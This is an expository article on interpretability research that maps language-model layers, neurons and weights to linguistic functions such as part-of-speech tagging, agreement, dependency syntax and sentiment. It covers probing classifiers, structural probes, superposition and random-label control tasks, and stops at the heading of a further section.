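# Mapping neural network layers and weights to linguistic functions such as part-of-speech tagging and sentiment detection

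## What it means to say that part of a network does a linguistic job

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It learns from ordinary text, without labels marking which words are nouns or which noun is the subject of a verb. Yet it puts plural verbs after plural subjects and continues an angry review in an angry tone. Researchers who map networks to linguistic functions want to know which part of the network is responsible for each of these abilities, and what evidence would show this. Their work is part of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the modern form of the question to 2015 and 2016. Researchers then were examining the neurons of recurrent networks, an older design that takes in a text one word at a time, and found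 some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length or negation. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers ran many studies to test whether a small classifier could recover word classes or semantic roles from a network's internal numbers.

### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Pythia-70m is a small open transformer with about 70 million weights and six layers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces how this model processes the words "The man I saw yesterday", after which it should predict "is" rather than "are".

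The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 50,304. Here there are five, one for each word. Every token has a number (" man", with its leading space, is 637), and the number picks out one row of a large table, a vector of 512 numbers. That row is the starting point of the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and both contribute by addition. For token $j$ at layer $\ell$,

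$$r_j^{\ell} = r_j^{\ell-1} + O_j^{\ell} + m_j^{\ell}$$

where $r$ is the residual stream, $O$ the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. Because layers only add, whatever the first row of numbers held about " man" is still there at layer 6 unless some layer has written something that cancels it.

The attention part is the only place where information crosses from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads. Each head multiplies every token's stream by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a matching score, and the head turns the scores into shares that sum to 1:

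$$a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i' \le j} \exp(q_j \cdot k_{i'}/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The head then sums the values, weighted by those proportions, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and writes the result to token $j$. The sum includes only token $j$ and the tokens before it, so "yesterday" can receive information from "man" but can't send any to it.

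The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the token's stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting coordinates, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 512 numbers. The coordinates between the two matrices are the neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives an example of how heads and MLPs divide the work. Once a head has brought "Golden Gate" into the stream of the token "Bridge", an MLP has to combine the two into a representation of one particular bridge.

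After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "yesterday" with a stored vector for every token in its list, and the closer the match, the more probable the token. Solinsky and Pakhomov first hypothesized how "is" becomes the most probable token. The word "man" would bring a mark for "singular", and a head whose query at "yesterday" matches the key at "man" would copy that mark forward. The head's output matrix would then convert it into a mark for "singular verb next", which the stored vectors for "is", "says" and "does" share. Their experiments supported the plural version of this hypothesis better than the singular one. When they removed the plural marks from a plural subject, the model switched to singular verbs, but the singular marks had less effect. They infer that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. If so, "man" leads to "is" largely because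 no plural mark arrives.

Every matrix in this account consists of weights, numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every text. The streams, queries, attention shares and neuron values are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. Replacing "man" with "men" changes the activations from the first row of numbers onwards, but none of the weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The activation measures how strongly the neuron fired on the current word, and the fixed vector consists of weights.

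Recordings of activations therefore show what information a network held at some point while it processed certain sentences, but not how it computed that information. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object to explanations that stop at activations because the weights and nonlinear functions do the computing, and a simplified model of the activations is hard to relate back to those weights and functions.

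### The linguistic functions

Part-of-speech tagging gives each word its class, such as noun, verb or adjective. A list of words and their classes would be enough to tag "cabinet", but not "drink", which is a noun in "she ordered a drink" and a verb in "they drink tea". Ambiguous words therefore test whether a network uses context. Pythia-70m can use only the context to the left of a word, while BERT, a 2018 model from Google trained to fill in blanked-out words, can also use the context to the right. Much of the older research used BERT.

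Subject-verb agreement is the rule that makes English speakers say "the keys to the cabinet are" and not "is". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this sentence wrong, though it would get most sentences right. Researchers often test agreement with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, and check which one the model assigns a higher probability.

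A dependency relation is a named link between a word and the word it depends on. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", "keys" is the subject, the first "the" is the determiner of "keys", and "cabinet" attaches to "keys" through "to". The links in a sentence form a tree. Agreement relies on the link between subject and verb, so experiments often cover both agreement and dependency relations.

Sentiment is the positive or negative judgement a text expresses. It is easy to detect in single words such as "good" and "dreadful", but harder in "not good", where the judgement depends on both words together. If a component activates on "good" even when "not" comes before it, it has detected only the word.

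All four categories come from linguists and the people who build labelled datasets. Barez and colleagues point out that the reusable pieces of information in a network may not match any concept humans have named. If no component fits "adjective", the problem may be the category as much as the method.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Layer 3 handles plurals" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before.

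1. The information is readable. From layer 3's activations, a researcher can tell plural nouns from singular ones, usually with a probe (a small classifier trained for the purpose).
2. The network uses it. If the researcher alters that information, the verb changes too.
3. The layer's weights compute it. Layer 3 works out the number for itself, and later parts depend on the result; it does not simply hand on what an earlier part wrote.
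4. The layer is dedicated to it. It does this and little else.

A probe can read a noun's number from a layer that did not compute it, even when the network does not use that information to choose the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that some of the marks Pythia-70m puts on plural nouns have no effect on the verb. Suppose that one of these marks is already in the embedding of "keys", and that a researcher trains a probe on the residual stream after layer 3. The probe separates plural from singular almost perfectly. But when the researcher deletes the mark, the model still writes "are", so the network was not using it for agreement. Layer 3 is also not dedicated to computing the noun's number, because the mark was in the embedding and the first three layers left it unchanged.

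The word "uses" always refers to a particular behaviour. The experiment in this example measured only verbs, so it would not reveal whether the same mark also helps the model choose "they" over "it" in the next sentence, which it might.

A probe can read a linguistic property from a network that has learned nothing. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotional scenes, because the neuroscientists had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that work on neural networks has the same problem, because probes and several other methods can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. For example, a random network preserves some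 information about which word it received, so a probe with enough labelled examples can itself learn that "cabinet" is a noun. Intervening on a network gives better evidence than probing it, but it can still mislead, since Méloux and colleagues include causal analyses among the methods that go wrong.

### Why one part seldom matches one job

The natural hope is for a plural neuron, a noun neuron and so on. There are three separate reasons not to assume them.

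A single coordinate of a network's vectors need not stand for a single concept. Solinsky and Pakhomov imagine a network with three-number vectors in which "noun" is (1, 0, 0), "singular" is (0, 1, 0) and "animal" is (0, 0, 1), so each position represents one concept. Now recode the three as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), and adjust the neighbouring weights to undo the change. As long as no nonlinear function intervenes, the outputs are identical, yet every position now mixes all three concepts, and a singular noun for an animal becomes (8, 1.5, 7). The residual stream is a space of this kind, so there is no reason for its individual coordinates to mean anything. Elhage, Hume and colleagues explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that MLP neurons differ because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which creates some pressure during training for concepts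 to line up with individual neurons.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input with its own direction in activation space. To show that superposition can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

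Superposition causes features to interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. A nonlinear function can filter out some of this noise, and the noise seldom does harm if features are rarely present together. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference. Only $n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can be at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Many properties of grammar and vocabulary are absent from most tokens, so language seems to meet the conditions for superposition. However, Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis,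 partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examines a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and attributes this mixed response to flaws in the architecture and weak tools rather than superposition. For language, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are truly polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders, the networks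 researchers train to untangle activations.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or its outputs. A neuron that looks polysemantic from its inputs can have a fairly plain effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Across the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

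Even if every neuron had exactly one job, a single job could still be shared among many neurons, and recent work suggests that jobs are often spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention layers of a small language model and found that the pieces with a recognisable role typically spanned several heads. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov found one plural feature that seemed to be only for words for humans, such as "children", and another that the model used to produce plural verbs only when other words separated the subject from the verb.

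Larger models spread the work over more neurons. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested at each step while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In a pseudonymous forum post, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept per token grew about twentyfold. Experiments are also harder to interpret when several components share a job. If three attention heads can each carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb, removing one may change nothing even though that head plays a part in agreement.

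### From a function to a tested rule

It is therefore best to start by choosing a function and a test case that distinguishes it from simpler shortcuts, such as subject-verb agreement across a phrase containing a noun of the other number. The researcher then chooses the size of component to study, which may be a layer, a head, a neuron, a learned feature or a single weight. The next step is to read the component's activations to see whether the information is there, and to run a control, such as the same probe on random labels, to find out how much of the success is due to the probe itself. The researcher should intervene only after these steps, either by ablation (removing the component or its effect) or by swapping in activations from another sentence, to see whether the model's choice of verb changes accordingly.

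If a component does a linguistic job, we should be able to state a rule for which inputs it matters on and what it does there, then test that rule on text that wasn't used to write it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set a weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. In Pythia-70m, the rules passed for 12.0% of the sampled weights on the text used to write them and for 5.0% on fresh text. The rules held up reliably over ten further samples for 0.4% of the weights.

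## Training a classifier on each layer to find part-of-speech and syntax

A layer is the largest component that researchers try to match with a linguistic function. They usually train a classifier, called a probe, on each layer's activations and compare the scores. A high score shows only that the information can be read from that layer, which is the weakest claim one can make about it. Comparing layers also shows how the information changes through the network. If a probe on layer 1 labels "drink" a noun in "they drink tea" and a probe on layer 4 labels it a verb, the processing in between has made the word's class easier to read.

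### The procedure

Probing starts with text in which every word already has a label. A common source is Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in many languages marked with word classes and dependency trees. Its English Web Treebank has about 255,000 words from blogs, online journals and other websites, all annotated by hand. The researcher trains the probes on most of the sentences and tests them on the rest.

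The network then processes the sentences with its weights frozen. If training the classifier also changed those weights, the network would adapt to the tagging task, and the score would no longer measure what it had learned from plain text. At each word, the researcher records the token's starting vector (layer 0) and the residual stream after every layer. Layer 0 contains no information about the neighbouring words, so its score shows how well the classifier can tag from the word alone.

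Probes recover less information from the attention output of each layer than from the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on both to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In the middle layers, accuracy was roughly 20 to 40% on the attention output and 60 to 90% on the residual stream.

Labels apply to whole words, but a model may split a rare word into several tokens, each with its own vector. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged the vectors of a word's tokens and therefore considered their results a lower bound. Li and Subramani used only the last token's vector, which suits a model that reads from left to right because only that vector can hold information about the whole word. They list this choice as a limitation because it may not be best for every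 model.

The probe itself can be very simple. Li and Subramani stacked the recorded vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels as the rows of a matrix $Y$, with a 1 in the column of the right class and 0 elsewhere. The weights of their linear probe then follow from one formula,

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant (0.01 here) that keeps the weights from growing large. To label a new word, the researcher multiplies its vector by $W$ and takes the class with the highest number. A linear probe can draw only flat boundaries, so it succeeds only if the classes already lie apart in activation space. A nonlinear probe puts a small hidden layer in between and can separate classes that are tangled together. It usually scores a little higher, but Li and Subramani's control with random labels suggested that some of the extra accuracy came from memorising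 words.

Finally, the researcher scores every probe on the held-out sentences and plots accuracy against layer depth. All the probes share the same sentences and settings, so differences in accuracy should come from the layers.

The procedure goes back to work on translation. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained recurrent networks to translate TED talks, froze the part that processes the source sentence, and trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict parts of speech from its activations. They reasoned that a nonlinear classifier should be able to extract the information in good activations. A linear classifier scored lower but showed similar trends.

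Belinkov and colleagues used translation networks with two layers. Tagging accuracy generally rose from the word vectors to layer 1 and then dropped at layer 2, although adding that layer improved the translations. The researchers suggested that the lower layer specialised in word structure and the upper one in meaning. What a network learns about word classes also depends on its training task. When they trained a network to copy Arabic sentences instead of translating them, it copied them almost perfectly, but its activations were less useful for tagging than those of the translation networks.

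### Turning scores into a location in BERT

The layer where a score peaks is easy to find in a two-layer network, but harder to find in BERT-large, which has 24 layers and whose scores can rise over many of them. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) wanted a single number for each task to measure how far up the network the information lay.

To compare tasks as different as tagging and finding what a pronoun refers to, they used edge probing, a method from Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) that puts every task in the same format. The probe receives the vectors of one or two stretches of the sentence and must predict a label. For part of speech, the stretch is a single token. For a dependency relation, there are two stretches, and the label is the name of the link between them. The probe gets no vectors from the rest of the sentence, so any information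 it uses about the context must already be in those tokens' vectors.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick chose eight tasks:

- part of speech
- constituents (phrases such as "the old man")
- dependencies
- named entities
- semantic roles (who did what to whom)
- coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing)
- semantic proto-roles (finer properties of a participant, such as whether it acted on purpose)
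- relations between two nouns

They computed two numbers for each task. For the first, they gave the probe a weighted sum of all the layers. For token $i$ in a network with $L$ layers, the sum is

$$\gamma\,\big(s_0\,\mathbf{h}_{i,0} + s_1\,\mathbf{h}_{i,1} + \dots + s_L\,\mathbf{h}_{i,L}\big)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{i,\ell}$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, $\gamma$ is a scaling factor, and the mixing weights $s_0$ to $s_L$ are positive and sum to 1. The probe learns the mixing weights during its own training, so a layer that helps with the task should end up with a larger share. The centre of gravity is the average layer under those shares:

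$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

For the other number, they trained a series of probes. The probe $P_0$ had only layer 0 to work with, $P_1$ had layers 0 and 1, and so on up to all 24. They called the improvement from adding layer $\ell$ the differential score,

$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{Score}(P_\ell) - \mathrm{Score}(P_{\ell-1})$$

and averaged the layers in proportion to it, which gives the expected layer:

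$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{1\,\Delta_1 + 2\,\Delta_2 + \dots + L\,\Delta_L}{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_L}$$

Roughly, this is the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, among the examples that need any context at all.

Both measures put part of speech earliest, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, though later work has disputed this order. The measures differed considerably in which layers they identified. Scores improved most in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explained this difference by noting that many examples can be guessed early from shallow statistics, whereas the highest mixing weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score, where the model resolves the hard examples.

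For noun relations and proto-roles, the mixing weights were close to uniform, and the score improved gradually over nearly all the layers. If all 25 vectors (layers 0 to 24) had the same weight, the centre of gravity would be exactly 12, so a centre near 12 can mean either that the information is concentrated around layer 12 or that no layer stands out. Tenney and colleagues reported how far each set of weights was from uniform, which helps to tell the two cases apart.

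The expected layer has a different weakness, which is easiest to see in a small network. This table uses invented scores for a network with four layers.

| Invented task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising curve | 70 | 80 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 1.75 |
| Flat curve | 96.0 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.2 | 3.0 |
| Flat curve with a small dip | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.1 | −3.0 |

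On the rising curve, the improvements are 10, 6, 3 and 1, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×6 + 3×3 + 4×1) / 20 = 1.75, a fair summary because half of the total gain comes at layer 1. On the flat task, the probe reaches nearly all of its final score at layer 0, but the expected layer is 3.0, which makes the task appear to depend on the upper layers. This happens because the formula divides by the total gain, which is the final score minus the score at layer 0. When that gain is only 0.2 points, a change of 0.1 points at any layer can move the expected layer by one or more. In the last row, small drops in the score produce an expected layer that does not exist.

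A probe with access to more layers should never do worse, but it can overfit to the training sentences and score lower, as Tenney and colleagues saw in BERT's last one or two layers. In their data, 89% of the part-of-speech tags were already right at layer 0, so the expected layer describes at most the remaining 11%. Context helped with the word "basque" in "saturday's incident was the sixth petro basque spill this year", which the probe labelled as part of a proper noun from layer 2 of the smaller BERT-base.

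de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, looked more closely at those harder words. They trained a separate part-of-speech probe on each of 13 layers, counting layer 0, in a Dutch BERT and in a multilingual one. All 26 probes agreed on the right tag for 85% of the test words. Among the other 1,720 words, the pattern depended on the class. Probes got better at closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, over roughly the first six layers and then stayed level. They recognised nouns early, kept improving on verbs for longer, and became worse at adjectives and adverbs in the later layers. A single location for "part of speech" averages over all of these.

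de Vries and colleagues also found layers where the cumulative probe improved while the probe on that layer alone got worse. Such a layer seems to have added some information about word classes and made other information harder to read. It makes sense to plot both curves, because the cumulative one hides the loss.

### A parse tree as a set of distances

Edge probing gives the probe two words at a time and tests the link between them. Hewitt and Manning asked whether the vectors of a sentence contain its whole dependency tree. Their method uses the distance between two words, which is the number of links on the path between them in the tree. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the method, uses the example *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. Here "chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, although it is right next to "was" in the sentence.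 Given all the distances, one can rebuild the tree by joining the words that are one link apart.

The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that maps each word's vector into a smaller space. There the squared distance between two words should equal their distance in the tree:

$$d_B(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)^2 = \big(B(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)\big)^\top \big(B(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)\big)$$

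Training adjusts $B$ to make the average error as small as possible over all pairs of words in all sentences $s$ of a parsed corpus:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j)^2 \Big|$$

Here $d_T$ is the distance in the tree and $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence. Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because that worked better in practice. Geometry also explains why squaring can work. Suppose every link in the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, two words four links apart are then separated by a distance of 2, and the square of that distance is 4, the number of links.

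To score the probe, they connected the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total distance and measured the percentage of true links it contained. This percentage, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), does not measure whether the probe finds which word depends on which or what kind of link joins them. BERT-large scored highest at layer 15, with 82.5%. BERT-base reached 79.8% at layer 7, and ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, reached 77.0% at its first layer.

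Three baselines show how much of this score is easy to reach. Linking every word to the next gives 48.9, and ELMo's word vectors without any context gave 26.8. When Hewitt and Manning passed those vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, the score rose to 59.8, so much of the score is possible without training that layer. BERT-large scored almost 23 points higher, and that gap is a better measure of what it had learned than its full score.

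A companion probe gives the links a direction. It trains a matrix so that the squared length of a word's transformed vector matches the word's depth in the tree, its number of links from the root. On layer 16 of BERT-large, this probe identified the root in 90.1% of sentences. BERT-large has 1,024 dimensions per token, but allowing the distance probe's matrix $B$ more than 64 or 128 did not improve the trees.

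The main doubt about these results is whether the probe relies on grammar alone, since words that often go together in meaning are also often linked in the syntax tree. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tested probes on sentences of nonsense words and concluded that word meaning does help them. With one of the probes, GPT-2 scored below a simple baseline, while BERT still beat it by 20.4 UUAS points.

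The probe is also biased towards links between nearby words. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two 32-layer decoders, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. (A decoder, like Pythia-70m, predicts the next token from the text before it.) In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered the probe's accuracy on their link by about 40 percentage points. For very deeply nested structures, the probe was no more accurate than the raw activations without a trained matrix. Word predictability made little difference. Overall, the probes still recovered links far better than the baselines, but they are weakest on the long-distance links that make agreement a hard test.

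### The curves in current models

Because BERT also uses the words to the right, its curves need not hold for decoders. Li and Subramani covered both, with 25 models up to 8 billion weights. Their probes predicted a word's inflection (plural, past tense, comparative and so on) rather than its part of speech. A probe that can tell past tenses from plurals has also separated many verbs from nouns, so the curves are a reasonable guide. These are some of their scores for English with linear probes, in per cent, by depth in the network:

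| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Inflection | 93.6 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Inflection | 91.5 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| BERT-base | Base form | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Base form | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
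| Qwen2.5-7B | Base form | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |

Classifier scores for inflection rise by 3.7 to 6.2 points in the first quarter of the network. From there to three quarters of the depth, they vary by no more than 1.1 points in any of these four models. Scores peak at 25% of the depth in Qwen2.5-7B and at 75% in Llama-3-8B, but differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to call one model "early" and the other "late". Classifiers can read inflection from almost every layer.

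Probes recover a word's base form less accurately in deeper layers, most of all in BERT. Li and Subramani suggest that the models keep grammatical features because these constrain the form of the words, but retain less about the current word's identity as they incorporate context. They also allow that the decline may occur because there are far more base forms than inflections, and the probes make most of their errors on rare words.

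*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) predicts word classes from the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which are the coordinates of the sparse code it learns for a network's activations. Performance was generally stable across the layers of a large language model, but each class relied on partly different latents at different depths. Stable performance therefore does not mean that all the layers store the information in the same way.

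Probes for syntax trees show a clearer peak across layers. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on every layer of 32 open models. They first subtracted each word's layer 0 vector to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning. UUAS typically peaked in the middle layers, and for most models the best layer was in the first half. In BERT-large, the best layer had been a little past the middle.

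The structural probe is still used in 2026, with small changes. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) trains one 64-dimensional probe per layer on ordinary annotated sentences, then applies it without further training to questions in which a word has moved from its usual place. The effects on these questions were modest, about 5 to 20% of the typical distance between two words.

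For other properties, how accuracy changes across layers can depend on the model. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) used classifiers to separate idiomatic from conventional sentences. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy rose steeply up to the middle layers and reached 97.5% between layer 12 and layer 16, the output layer. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy was highest at layer 0, at 85%, and mostly declined after that. Layer 0 contains no context, so the classifier must have identified many of the sentences by their vocabulary.

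If a study probes only one layer, the last is often a poor choice. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares probes on the final layer with probes 60% of the way through the model, on tasks that label whole sentences. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe on the earlier layer scored 58.9% on the sentiment of Bulgarian shop reviews, compared with 53.1% for the final layer. On DBpedia topics, the scores were 93.3% for the earlier layer and 91.3% for the final one.

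These curves do not show how well a model will handle grammar when it produces text. Agarwal and colleagues compared their probe scores with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 English minimal pairs, and found no significant relationship. The structural probe's score accounted for only about 5% of the variation between models. On four especially hard sets of pairs, they checked whether the probe had found the link that mattered, such as the link from subject to verb. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40 to 60% of cases.

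Iyer and Shani (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Every Part Has Its Role*. They trained Llama-3-8B further on sentences with nouns, verbs or adjectives replaced by related words. The versions that improved most on other tasks were not necessarily those whose internal representations changed most, as measured partly with linear probes.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares linear probes with the models' own answers on who is leaving in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). In Qwen3 models, the probes could identify who was leaving, and their accuracy stayed high through the final layers. For Qwen3-14B Instruct, the best probe was right every time, while the model's own answers were right 79% of the time. The test had only 48 sentences, and the probe's figure is the best over all layers and several combinations of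 tokens, so it somewhat overstates the probe's accuracy. In Gemma-4 E4B, the best probe reached only 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

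## Checking that the classifier has not learned the task itself

If a probe predicts part of speech from a layer's activations with 97% accuracy, the network may have computed each word's class and encoded it there in an easily readable form. But the probe may instead have identified each word and learned its usual class from the training data. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a probe that maps the embedding of "walk" to "verb" and ignores the word's role in the sentence. Such a probe scores well because most words nearly always belong to the same class. A probe with hidden layers can also combine separate pieces of information into a category that the network never computed.

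### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their control task keeps the sentences, the activations and the list of tags, but gives every word type (every distinct word form) a random tag. If "cabinet" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence, in both the training and the test data. Common tags come up more often in the draw, so the mix of labels resembles the real one. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags. A probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag, and for words that occur only in the test data it has to guess. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

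$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real tags} - \text{accuracy on random tags}$$

Hewitt and Liang used 39,832 sentences and 45 tags to train their probes on ELMo, which has two recurrent layers above its word vectors. They also tested an untrained recurrent layer on top of those word vectors. The table gives their results in per cent, with selectivity in percentage points.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
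|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | One hidden layer | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | One hidden layer | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the probe's hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. It also changes the errors. The nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined evidence that the word was plural with evidence that it was a name. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 to 10 coordinates raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random coordinates during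 training and is the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't help.

Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because word identity is easier to read from layer 1, so the probe can rely on it more there. Layer 2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher because its accuracy is 6.0 points lower than layer 1's on the random tags but only 0.6 points lower on the real ones. This is good evidence that word identity is less accessible in layer 2, but weaker evidence that layer 2 represents word classes better, which Hewitt and Liang left as an open question.

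The same linear probe scores from 65.2% to 75.7% on random tags, depending on the activations, so this control does not measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a method that prompts the model for the tags. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

To test probes for dependency links, Hewitt and Liang created arbitrary links in which each word type always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer learned these links slightly better than the real ones (93.0% against 92.3%). A simpler probe was more selective but found only 89.0% of the real links. Hewitt and Liang accept that a nonlinear probe may be the better choice for syntax if the researcher tunes it for selectivity.

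Selectivity is less useful when the word form determines the label. Li and Subramani found a selectivity of 40 to 60 points for inflection and close to zero for a word's base form, and concluded that surface correlations explain most of the high base-form scores. But "walked" has the base form "walk" in every sentence, so the real task can nearly be solved by memorising a word list, and subtracting control-task accuracy would leave little whatever the network had learned. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for character counts, rejects control tasks for that purpose on the grounds that memorised labels are not a relevant concern there.

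Researchers still regularly use the control for parts of speech. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* includes it, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity to measure how readable a property is in Pythia models.

### The objection from information theory

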